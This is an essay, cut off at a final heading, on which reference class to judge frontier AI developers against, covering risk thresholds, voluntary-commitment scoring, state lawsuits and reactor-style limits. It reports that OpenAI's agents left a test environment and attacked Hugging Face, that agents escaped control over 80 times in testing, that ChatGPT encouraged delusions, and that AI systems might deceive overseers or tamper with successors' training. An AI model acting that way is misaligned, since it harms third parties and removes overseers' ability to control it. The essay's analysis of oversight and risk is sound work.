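# Which reference class to judge frontier AI developers against

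## How the choice of comparison changes a verdict on an AI company

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability available. Regulators, customers, donors and critics disagree about how responsibly these companies behave. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from judging the companies against different things. One person may compare them with other technology companies, another with nuclear plants and airliners, and a third with the competence that building very capable AI safely would take. The reference class is the group of organisations or tasks with which someone compares a developer.

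The developers themselves say that the stakes are high. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* surveys the safety frameworks of twelve developers, which are their published policies for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks from their models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 covers cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation such as election interference, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI counts a risk as severe if, for instance, a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in one incident. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a similar list, with a section on machine-learning research and misalignment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic" only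 for worse harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. The definitions differ partly because OpenAI wrote its framework to meet new laws, while Anthropic deals with statutory definitions in separate documents.

Alignment is meant to prevent loss of control by making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Staff can check the work of a system weaker than themselves, but a stronger one is harder to align because it might deceive the people checking it. Anthropic particularly worries about AI systems used inside AI companies, which could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence people use to judge whether they are safe.

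### One case, many classes

The logician John Venn described the problem of choosing a reference class in the nineteenth century, using an imaginary man, John Smith, whose chances of survival an insurer wants to know. Smith belongs to the class of men his age, but also to the Englishmen, the consumptives and many others, and the death rate differs from class to class. When one class sits inside another, Venn thought the problem was mild, because the insurer can use the narrower class and stop narrowing when too few cases remain to give a stable figure. The problem is worse when classes only overlap. If nine in ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira and nine in ten consumptives benefit from it, the two statistics give opposite predictions for Smith, who is a consumptive Englishman. Venn would have used the figure for consumptives, since a man's lungs probably matter more to his health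 than his birthplace does, but he admitted that this reason came from outside the statistics.

Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That doesn't help with Smith's case if nobody has counted Englishmen with consumption in Madeira. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argued that the problem arises for every account of probability informative enough to guide action, including those that don't equate probability with frequency. His remedy was to treat probability as fundamentally conditional, so that Smith has one chance of dying given that he is English and another given that he has consumption, but no unconditional chance. Hájek conceded that this still leaves open which of the two to act on.

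*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that someone who predicts many individual outcomes at once can reduce the problem with purely statistical tools, but that these tools cannot settle a single case. Frontier AI is close to a single case. The narrowest natural class has about a dozen members and a few years of history, far too little to estimate how often such companies cause disasters. Wider classes offer more data, but about organisations that differ in the respects that matter most. The classes also overlap, as Smith's do, because a frontier developer is a software business that, by its own account, makes something that could kill a great many people.

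### Predicting conduct and setting duties

Venn's insurer wanted a prediction. People who judge companies usually also want to know what the company ought to do, and they often use the same comparison for both without noticing. A motor insurer uses the accident record of eighteen-year-olds to price a policy for one of them. The police hold him to the same speed limit as everyone else, and nobody proposes raising it for young men just because they tend to break it.

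High-reliability industries, where a single failure can kill many people, are a fair guide to what AI developers may owe the public but a poor guide to what they will do. In *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a safety researcher who used to work alongside engineers building missile guidance and space probes calls those engineers' practices "the bare minimum" for AI that could one day overpower humanity. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) The researcher adds that AI companies seem to lack the capability, the culture and the time for such work, and generally even the desire. It would be a mistake to predict from the record of nuclear operators that AI developers will be careful, or to conclude from developers' carelessness that they have no duty to be careful.

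The history of fast-growing technology companies is probably a decent guide to how a developer will act when a safety test conflicts with a launch date. It is a weak basis for deciding how a developer ought to act, because habits such as releasing early and fixing problems later developed in industries where a bad release mostly loses money and annoys people.

One objection is that companies cannot have a duty that nobody is able to meet. The post grants that nobody yet knows how to apply these engineering practices to AGI, but replies that someone needs to find out. A company that cannot meet the conditions for a dangerous activity can also refrain from it. Whether refraining would make the world safer is disputed and depends on what rivals would do next.

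### Three candidate classes

The ordinary-company standard consists of the practices expected of a well-run software or internet company. OpenAI meets part of it by aligning its security programme with ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and by undergoing SOC 2 evaluations, in which outside auditors examine a service company's controls. The words used to describe AI developers can also affect whether a reader compares them with ordinary companies. *Stop calling them labs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that laboratories do not compete for tens of billions in outside investment, and attributes the habit of calling these companies "labs" to marketing and historical accident. The objection is fair, because the word groups a large commercial business with university research groups before anyone has argued that it belongs there.

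The high-reliability standard consists of the practices and risk limits of fields such as nuclear power and aviation. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples of these limits. In American aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Applying such limits requires estimating the risk, and Koessler and colleagues judged that estimates for AI were still highly unreliable.

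The alignment-competence standard requires the organisational and technical ability a developer would need to build very capable AI without losing control of it. Its best-known statement is Yudkowsky's 2017 document *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. His dimensions are trustworthy command, the ability to keep research secret, security against spies, commitment to the common good, a deep understanding of how alignment can fail, and enough resources to stay ahead of less cautious projects. Unlike the other two classes, this one may have no past members. An introductory note to the document recommends rethinking from the ground up when a problem is unlike earlier ones, and compares those who rely on old playbooks to a First World War general who kept ordering frontal assaults on machine guns. The standard's value therefore depends on the analysis behind it. Yudkowsky's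 requirements for secrecy and security assume that a leading project will spend at least a year holding a system that could destroy the world if it leaked, so a reader who doubts that scenario has less reason to accept them.

### Absolute and relative judgements

After choosing a reference class, an assessor still has to decide whether to judge a developer against an absolute standard or relative to other developers. A developer meets or misses an absolute standard regardless of what others do. Either approach works with any of the three classes. For example, an assessor can require every developer to hold a security certificate or can rank developers by the quality of their security, and can do the same with competence at alignment. Published scorecards grade several companies side by side, so readers need to know whether a grade is absolute or relative.

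Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to bring the risk from its own models down to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. The third version, which took effect in February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do in any case from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. The company argues that total risk depends on every developer, and that if a careful one stopped to build safeguards while others pressed on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

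This argument may well be right about strategy, but it does not show that the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer could be the most careful in the industry and still fall short of what the public could reasonably demand. Some developers go further and measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a stated baseline, using models that rivals have already released as the baseline. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* examines this practice.

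### Thresholds for models, risks and organisations

Much confusion in these arguments comes from the word "threshold", which people use for lines drawn across quite different things.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's is the ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm that a company or society accepts, like the figure of one in a billion per flight-hour. Risk also depends on factors besides the model, such as how many people want to misuse it, whether they can access it, and how well prepared everyone else is. A competence threshold is a level of ability that an organisation must show before it may do something dangerous. Yudkowsky's standard for adequate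 security, for example, is that major governments should be unable to steal the project's secrets unnoticed without unusual effort.

A model's capabilities, the risk it poses and its developer's competence can vary separately. A careless company with a weak model crosses no capability threshold, but that isn't evidence of competence. A strong model with good safeguards may keep risk below a sensible limit. So when a developer announces that its latest model has not reached a threshold, the announcement usually describes only the model's capabilities, and the listener still has to ask how dangerous the model is and how competent the company is.

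Developers have encouraged the mix-up. Koessler and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's 2023 framework used the term "risk thresholds" for limits defined by what a model could do. The "risk tiers" in OpenAI's 2026 framework likewise describe abilities, such as giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. One good reason to rely on abilities is that evaluators can test them far more easily than they can estimate risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that a company first decide how much risk is too much, then map the routes by which a model could cause harm, and use that map to work out which abilities would push risk over the limit. Those abilities would become the capability thresholds, and the company would rely mainly on them in day-to-day decisions.

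Two years later, the first step was still difficult. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists how to define acceptable risk in a way that connects meaningfully with actual harms as an unsolved question. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that companies' capability thresholds differ so much that outsiders struggle to compare them or to verify that a model has crossed one. The paper proposes common thresholds and derives those for cyber and biological misuse from expected harm.

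### An invented company under three standards

This example and its figures are invented. An AI company finds 200 safety faults in a model before releasing it and fixes 180, or 90%. The median software company, counting faults the same way, fixes 60%. Compared with that median, the AI company looks excellent, because it releases the model with 20 known faults instead of the 80 that would remain at the median rate.

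Under an aviation-style limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours of use, the verdict depends on how dangerous the 20 remaining faults are, which the 90% figure doesn't measure. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in any hour of use, together they come to about 20 in a million, which is 20,000 times the limit. Fixing 99% of the faults would leave two, and the risk would still be 2,000 times the limit. If each of the 20 faults instead has a one-in-a-trillion chance per hour, the total is a fiftieth of the limit and the company passes. The median firm, with 80 faults remaining, would also pass.

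Finally, suppose that a single missed fault is fatal, as it might be in alignment if nobody can recall a system that has escaped control. The company then fails, because 20 known faults remain. Starting again with a new model would not help much. If that model also has 200 faults and the company has an independent 90% chance of dealing with each, its chance of dealing with them all is 0.9^200, which is less than one in a billion. At 99% per fault, the chance is about 13%. To be 99% sure of a model with no faults, the company could miss only about one fault in 20,000. These figures give only a sense of scale, because real faults are not independent, and a team that overlooks one will often overlook similar ones.

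The 90% also leaves out every fault that nobody found. If there were 50 of those, the company fixed 180 of 250, or 72%, and a rival that searched less thoroughly could report a higher rate. This omission may not matter in a comparison with other software firms, provided they all search about equally well. In a comparison with fields where one missed fault is fatal, the unfound faults may determine the verdict.

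### What to write down first

The same facts about the invented company produce three verdicts, so before choosing a reference class, an assessor should write down who is judging, what decision follows and which error would do more harm. Suppose a retailer wants to use the company's model to answer questions about late parcels. If it wrongly accepts the product, it faces complaints and refunds, and if it wrongly rejects it, it spends some months with a worse one. The retailer can get most of what it needs from the software median. A regulator might instead be deciding whether the same company may release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Wrongly approving the release could kill thousands of people, which a later patch couldn't undo. If the regulator wrongly refuses, it delays the model's benefits and, if Anthropic is right about the race, may hand the lead to a developer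 with weaker safeguards. The regulator should also write down the harm from wrongly refusing, with an estimate of how likely it is.

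## Judging developers as ordinary technology companies

A retailer choosing a chatbot to answer questions about late parcels can draw on decades of experience with buying software. Over that time, software companies, their customers and lawmakers have settled on what a well-run technology business does. Outsiders can check most of these practices using public evidence.

| Practice | Where it comes from | What an assessor can check |
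|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Software engineering, where early repairs usually cost less than late ones | Published test results for the version on sale, including the failures |
| Security certification | Business customers who wanted outside proof, such as ISO 27001 or SOC 2 | The date of the certificate and the systems it covers |
| Coordinated disclosure of flaws | Security researchers and software makers | A public contact, a deadline for repairs and a promise not to sue honest researchers |
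| Bug bounties | Browser makers; Netscape offered rewards for reported flaws in 1995 | Whether the rewards cover the AI model as well as the website |
| Blameless incident reviews | Web companies, which borrowed them from aviation and medicine | Published accounts of causes, with dates for the repairs |
| Privacy | Data-protection law, above all the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | What data the company trains on, and how it treats children's data |
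| Truthful marketing | Consumer-protection law | The evidence behind each safety claim |
| Keeping public promises | Contract law and the law on deceptive practices | Each promise, its date and what the company then did |

Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the company privately and publishes it only after the company has had time to fix it. In a blameless review, staff work out how an incident happened without looking for someone to blame, because people who fear punishment hide their mistakes.

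The law requires technology companies to protect privacy, market truthfully and, to some extent, keep their promises. Other expectations of them are mostly custom. A company may lose customers if it ignores custom, and it can still lose in court after following custom if a judge finds the whole industry too lax. In a business survey for Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 60% of organisations named the GDPR as an influence on their responsible-AI decisions, while 36% named ISO/IEC 42001, a newer standard for managing AI.

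The average company is not a demanding standard. It scored 2.3 on the survey's four-point scale of responsible-AI practice, where 3 means having all the necessary practices in place. The share of businesses with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. Business leaders in many industries reported these figures about their own companies, and the data exclude China. Still, the figures suggest that a developer could do better than the average company while lacking practices that the surveyors consider necessary.

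### Promises and performance

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, on matters ranging from testing to bug bounties, and Apple signed the following year. Nobody set up a way to check whether the companies kept them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if the researchers found evidence in its own publications up to the end of 2024.

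The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%) and Google (76.7%), and Apple came last with 13.3%. The companies did worst at protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. They averaged 17% there, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but the individual companies' scores add up to 8 of a possible 48 points, which is 17%.) Scores for rewarding outsiders who report flaws averaged 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero. Secrecy probably doesn't explain those low scores, because a bounty only works if people know about it.

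Some low scores have innocent explanations. Several signatories do little model development, so they have few weights to guard, and a company may have good reason to keep its security measures private. Meta scored zero for securing weights, but it had published the weights of its main models. Some high scores are also misleading. Companies averaged 92.2% on watermarking and similar ways of marking AI-generated media, partly because those that make no audio or images received the points anyway.

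Disclosure seems to have got worse since then. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they reveal about their models, averaged 58 out of 100 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition added questions and companies, so part of the drop may reflect a harder test.

Stanford HAI also looked at which test results developers had published for seven leading models of late 2025. Nearly all the models had results on the usual tests of coding, mathematics and general knowledge. Most results on shared tests of safety, fairness and factual accuracy were missing, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of these tests. Developers also run their own safety tests, but customers can't use those to compare products.

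The AI Incident Database, which collects cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. This rise doesn't show that developers have become more careless, because the use of AI has also grown and some of the incidents are crimes by users, such as scammers copying the website of the bankrupt retailer Joann Fabrics.

### The argument that AI is a normal technology

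*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best case for treating AI companies much like other companies. They group AI with electricity, cars and the internet, which changed the world but gave institutions time to adapt.

They think developers and the businesses that deploy AI have the main responsibility for preventing accidents, with market pressure often being enough and regulation filling the gaps. They accept that competition can make companies cut corners, as it did in American steamboats, mines, meatpacking and early aviation. Companies in those industries could leave other people to bear the cost of accidents, and they stopped competing this way once regulators made them pay. Their modern example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo pulled ahead while the more aggressive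 Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They concede that social media went differently, because harm is much harder to trace to a particular feed than to a particular car, and they expect the same to be true of some uses of AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor think a developer can do only so much to prevent misuse. A model cannot distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a thief's, so most of the protection has to come from email filters, browsers and staff training. They call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that the true risk may be zero. They argue that a business would not let a system make important decisions until it had done well at less important ones, and that a system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail early.

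This works well for faults that show up in everyday use, but less well for a system that behaves well only while people are testing it. The essay treats such deception as an engineering problem and predicts that AI will help detect it, so its argument depends heavily on detection keeping up. The argument also assumes that people decide what a system has access to. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, which nobody had given them access to.

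Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a company might be so big that its failure would bring down civilisation, and then it would be little comfort that the market eventually punishes carelessness. They propose preventing such concentrations of power, but that is a task for governments and does not help an assessor judge a company that is already that big.

In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson revisited their thesis in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He accepted their view of jobs but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, because AI can acquire dangerous abilities that its developers did not foresee. He thought this could justify the government keeping some products off the market. They replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that such restrictions would gain a few months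 at most, since models that anyone can download are not far behind the best ones. They would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

Their precedent is computer security. Worms did billions of dollars of damage, and the industry responded with bug bounties, automated testing and better patching, without restrictions on computers or the internet. They admit that the transition was painful and that AI could put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. The precedent is a good argument for the practices on the checklist. But the software industry learned many of them only after being attacked, which was tolerable because the losses were mostly money and time.

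"Normal technology" also covers much more than ordinary software. Cars and aircraft are normal technologies, and governments regulate both closely. Narayanan and Kapoor think the right analogy for accidents with deployed AI is nuclear power, not nuclear weapons. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, the essay's argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation. Someone could agree with the whole essay and still want stricter rules for an AI developer than for a company that makes accounting software.

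### The states' suits against OpenAI

Most of the harms that have reached the courts so far are those of a faulty product. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) filed coordinated suits on 14 October, and Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* covers a similar one from Texas.

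*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states' main charge is that OpenAI claimed without good grounds that its products were safe. The states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and helped with violence and suicide or failed to discourage them. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

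Nearly all of this matches an item on the checklist. On marketing, Florida objects to advertisements that promised parents "always-on teen safety protections", according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. On promises, the eight states say OpenAI did not fulfil its pledge to spend a larger share of computing power on safety research. On testing, they say it rushed from one model to the next.

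OpenAI is also the company that came first in the study of the White House commitments. The two facts are compatible because Wang and colleagues looked for documents, while the states are concerned with what happened to users, and ChatGPT has more users than any other chatbot.

In its reply, reported in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI said that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, that no system can be perfect, and that it would work with states on policies for the whole industry. Much of this compares the company with its rivals, but being ahead of them does not answer the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its own product.

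The company's argument about timing is stronger. It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that the allegations may all concern earlier events. The states doubt that the current version is less dangerous, and Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, said in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

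A few of the claims go beyond product harms. Iowa brought a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and Idaho wrote of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". California sued the following month, focusing on what the company does before it releases a model (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* holds AI developers to a duty to act safely "like any business". The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it strictly controlled its tests while breaking its own internal policies. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

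If California wins, a law written for ordinary businesses will apply to frontier research. But the law on deception depends on a gap between what a company said and what it did, so a developer that promised less would face less liability under it. California also relies on public-nuisance law, where promises matter less. After the July attack, a coalition of attorneys general led by Iowa's had already asked OpenAI to stop the tests that caused it until the company could show it could run them in a controlled way. That request amounts to a competence threshold, which makers of ordinary products such as payroll software rarely face.

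### Repairing faults after release

Software companies tolerate faults in their products because they can usually fix them with an update, and most customers lose only a few hours.

Judging xAI as an ordinary technology company worked reasonably well in July 2025. After an update relaxed the safety filters of its chatbot, Grok, the chatbot began to produce antisemitic abuse and praise Hitler. xAI removed the posts and temporarily suspended Grok's text replies. Critics argued that the company should have foreseen the result, but the fault was one that a software company could correct.

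Fixing a product later does much less for the harms in the states' suits. An update may protect the next teenager who talks to ChatGPT about suicide, but it can't help one who has died. Cars and ladders kill people too, and the law has long dealt with their makers, so such deaths alone don't put OpenAI outside the class of ordinary companies. But even on a fairly ordinary view of a company's duties, releasing early and fixing later is a poor rule for products that many vulnerable people will use.

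The attack on Hugging Face fits the pattern of release and later repair worst, because it came from experimental models that hadn't been released. It lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face got in touch. A company can't repair a fault it hasn't noticed. It also can't update a model whose weights other people have downloaded, unless they choose to install the new version.

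None of these cases is a catastrophe of the kind developers describe. A strict version of the ordinary standard, closer to the rules for cars than to those for phone apps, would cover most of what has gone wrong so far. The case for a more demanding reference class depends on harms that have not happened yet.

Part of that case comes from the developers. OpenAI has a published policy on severe risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, and spreadsheet companies have nothing like it. If OpenAI is right about the danger, the norms for spreadsheet companies are too weak for it. If it is exaggerating to impress investors, it is breaking the ordinary rule about truthful marketing. It may also be sincere and wrong, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would have to say about its fears of misaligned AI. An assessor who agrees with them can keep to the ordinary class, but should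 be able to explain why people so close to the technology have misjudged it. In its complaint, California quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

### Credit for a document that ordinary companies never write

People who use this class often mistake a safety framework for evidence that a developer is unusually responsible, because hardly any other technology company has published a long policy on catastrophic risk. A warehouse that stores chlorine may also have more safety paperwork than a neighbour that stores only furniture, but that difference doesn't show whether its plan for chlorine leaks would work.

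Scoring methods can contain the mistake. Wang and colleagues gave credit for steps that matched a commitment even when a company's other conduct worked against it. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They disclosed this choice, which they made to treat companies consistently because the White House had not said what would count as protecting children. They recommended that future commitments state a precise goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

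Publishing a framework has some value, because outsiders can criticise it, staff can appeal to it, and a state can hold the company to its word. To give credit for more than that, an assessor has to read the framework and find out which test result would stop a release, who has the authority to stop it, and whether the company has ever followed the framework when that was expensive. The assessor also has to decide whether the risk the company accepts is low enough. Comparing it with other software companies doesn't help with that decision, because they have never had to decide how large a chance of killing thousands of people is acceptable.

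## Judging developers by the rules of nuclear power and aviation

Nuclear and aviation regulators have had to decide how large a chance of mass death is acceptable, and have published their answers. Their industries have also developed working habits meant to keep operators within those limits. These habits transfer to AI much more easily than the limits do.

### Where the limits come from

Regulators calculated the limit for airliners, one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, from past accident rates. Serious accidents were happening about once in a million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident in ten million hours. They assumed that about a hundred different failures could bring down an airliner and divided the allowance equally among them, so the one-in-a-billion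 limit applies to each kind of failure rather than to the whole aircraft. American and European rules also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable the aircraft's designers think that failure is.

Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals, a reactor should add at most 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face. About 5 Americans in 10,000 died in accidents each year, so a reactor could add at most 5 deaths a year per 10 million people. This risk is hard to calculate for a particular plant, so the Commission's staff mostly use two simpler benchmarks: core damage at most once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, and a large early release of radioactivity at most once in 100,000 years. A plant that misses one of these goals doesn't automatically lose its licence.

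Britain treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For workers, the Health and Safety Executive sets the upper limit at 1 in 1,000. Between the upper and lower limits, an operator may carry on only after making the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In 1949, after a roadway in a coal mine collapsed and killed a miner, an English court explained the phrase to mean that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes.

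An invented example shows the effect of "grossly". A safety system would cut the yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people from 2 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000. On average it would save a hundredth of a life a year, or 0.4 lives over forty years. If the regulator values a life at £2 million, the benefit is £800,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the system at a price of £3 million. Under ALARP the operator would probably have to buy it, because British regulators may require spending of up to ten times the benefit where the hazard is grave. The sums can be much larger for an AI developer. A safeguard that cut the chance of a catastrophe killing a million people by 1 in 10,000 would save 100 lives on average, worth £200 million even without the tenfold multiplier.

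British regulators also set limits for accidents that kill many people at once. The Health and Safety Executive's 2001 guidance, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, calls the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people intolerable if it exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The Office for Nuclear Regulation is stricter and wants the risk of an accident at a new nuclear site killing 100 or more people to stay below 1 in 100,000 a year.

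Nobody can confirm such figures by observation, because one aircraft would have to fly for 114,000 years to complete a billion hours. Engineers instead list the faults that could start an accident, look up how often each pump, valve or sensor fails, and calculate how often the failures would coincide. The results tend to underestimate the risk because the list omits faults nobody anticipated. Five commercial reactors have suffered severe core damage (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, or about one per 6,700 if Fukushima counts as a single accident. All five designs predate the American benchmark of one per 10,000, which explains some of the difference.

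The aviation industry has also failed to anticipate some dangers. Boeing's 737 MAX passed certification although its flight-control software could push the nose down after a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it. Two planes crashed after such false readings, killing 346 people.

### Christiano's estimate beside the reactor limit

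No AI developer publishes a comparable figure for its own models, but some people close to the companies give personal estimates. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level.

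Two months later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Christiano how likely AI was to take over or disempower humanity within the next 6 to 12 months. Speaking as a private citizen, he answered that the coming year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", according to the transcript in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). He put the risk significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down.

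His wording is loose, and his estimate depends on how he defines the harm. At a lecture in Toronto about a week earlier, he had said "maybe 20 percent" for a broader harm, in which misalignment stops people living normally because they are dead, enslaved or caught up in the damage. He also compared the fastest possible development to a coin flip. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026) opens as though the coin flip were his overall forecast, which it wasn't.

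With 10% as the working figure, the division is easy.

| Limit | What it applies to | How many times larger 10% a year is |
|---|---|---|
| Accident with 50 or more deaths: 1 in 5,000 a year | One British industrial site | 500 |
| Core damage: 1 in 10,000 a year | One American reactor | 1,000 |
| Accident with 100 or more deaths: 1 in 100,000 a year | One British nuclear site | 10,000 |
| Catastrophic failure: 1 in a billion per hour | One kind of failure in an airliner that never lands | About 11,400 |

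These ratios are informative mainly because they are so large. Christiano could be a hundred times too pessimistic and his figure would still be ten times the benchmark for core damage. A sceptic who gives him a 1% chance of being right, and otherwise puts the risk at zero, has an overall estimate of 1% of 10%, or 1 in 1,000, which is also ten times the benchmark. To get down to the benchmark, the sceptic can give Christiano at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. But the same reasoning would let any credible person with an alarming forecast determine the answer, which is a good reason for regulators to ask for a calculation they can inspect.

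But the comparison overstates the gap in probability, because Christiano's 10% covers every developer in the world, while the benchmark covers one reactor. If each of the world's roughly 420 power reactors ran exactly at the benchmark, the chance of core damage somewhere in a given year would be 1 − 0.9999^420, or about 4%, and 10% is only two and a half times that. The comparison also leaves out the difference in severity. The accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time, whereas an AI takeover could kill or subjugate everyone.

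The British limit on a member of the public's risk of death is a fairer comparison because it applies to individuals. If a takeover had a 50% chance of killing any given person (an assumption made only for the arithmetic), a 10% chance of takeover in a year would mean a 5% risk of death that year, 500 times the limit.

The biggest difference is in how people arrive at the numbers. A reactor's figure rests on failure rates that engineers have measured for thousands of similar parts. Christiano's rests on his judgement of how quickly AI will improve and whether anyone will be able to control it. Narayanan and Kapoor think the true risk of catastrophic misalignment may be zero. The lack of a takeover so far does little to settle the question, because ten years without one are compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a yearly risk as high as 26%, and the systems that worry Christiano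 did not exist in those years. So an assessor can't conclude from the ratio that AI companies are a thousand times as dangerous as a nuclear plant, but can use it to press a developer for its own estimate and the reasoning behind it.

Christiano's practical advice resembles an order to shut down a plant until the operator repairs it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can keep the algorithms from being stolen. He expects this to take months and admits that few people share his view.

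### The people asking for nuclear methods

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, has argued for the methods of nuclear power and aviation more than for their numbers. He resigned in October 2026 and gave his reasons in The Atlantic. He had led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*.

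Robinson criticizes the habit of releasing early and fixing later. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", which grow as systems become more capable (quoted more fully in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He would replace it with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen's *Former OpenAI Employee Says AI Should Be Regulated Like Nuclear Power Plants*, 2026), so that one person's mistake cannot lead to disaster. He wrote that AI companies don't know how to work like this, "but other people do".

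OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that in the same week the company shelved the launch of a model called Astra because it had failed OpenAI's own safety tests. A careful nuclear operator would have done the same. But shelving the launch only partly answers Robinson, because the incidents he cites happened during testing, before any launch decision.

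The management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj, in an October 2026 opinion piece, *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, calls the largest AI firms hostages of one another because one reckless firm can push the rest into following it. He thinks government regulation is essential but wants the companies to act before it arrives, and he cites the nuclear industry as one that managed to regulate itself. American nuclear operators do review one another's plants, but they work under a government agency that can close a plant, and AI developers have no such agency over them. After a White House meeting in late September, AI executives committed to internal controls and outside analysts as an alternative to government rules.

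### Layers, near misses and safety cases

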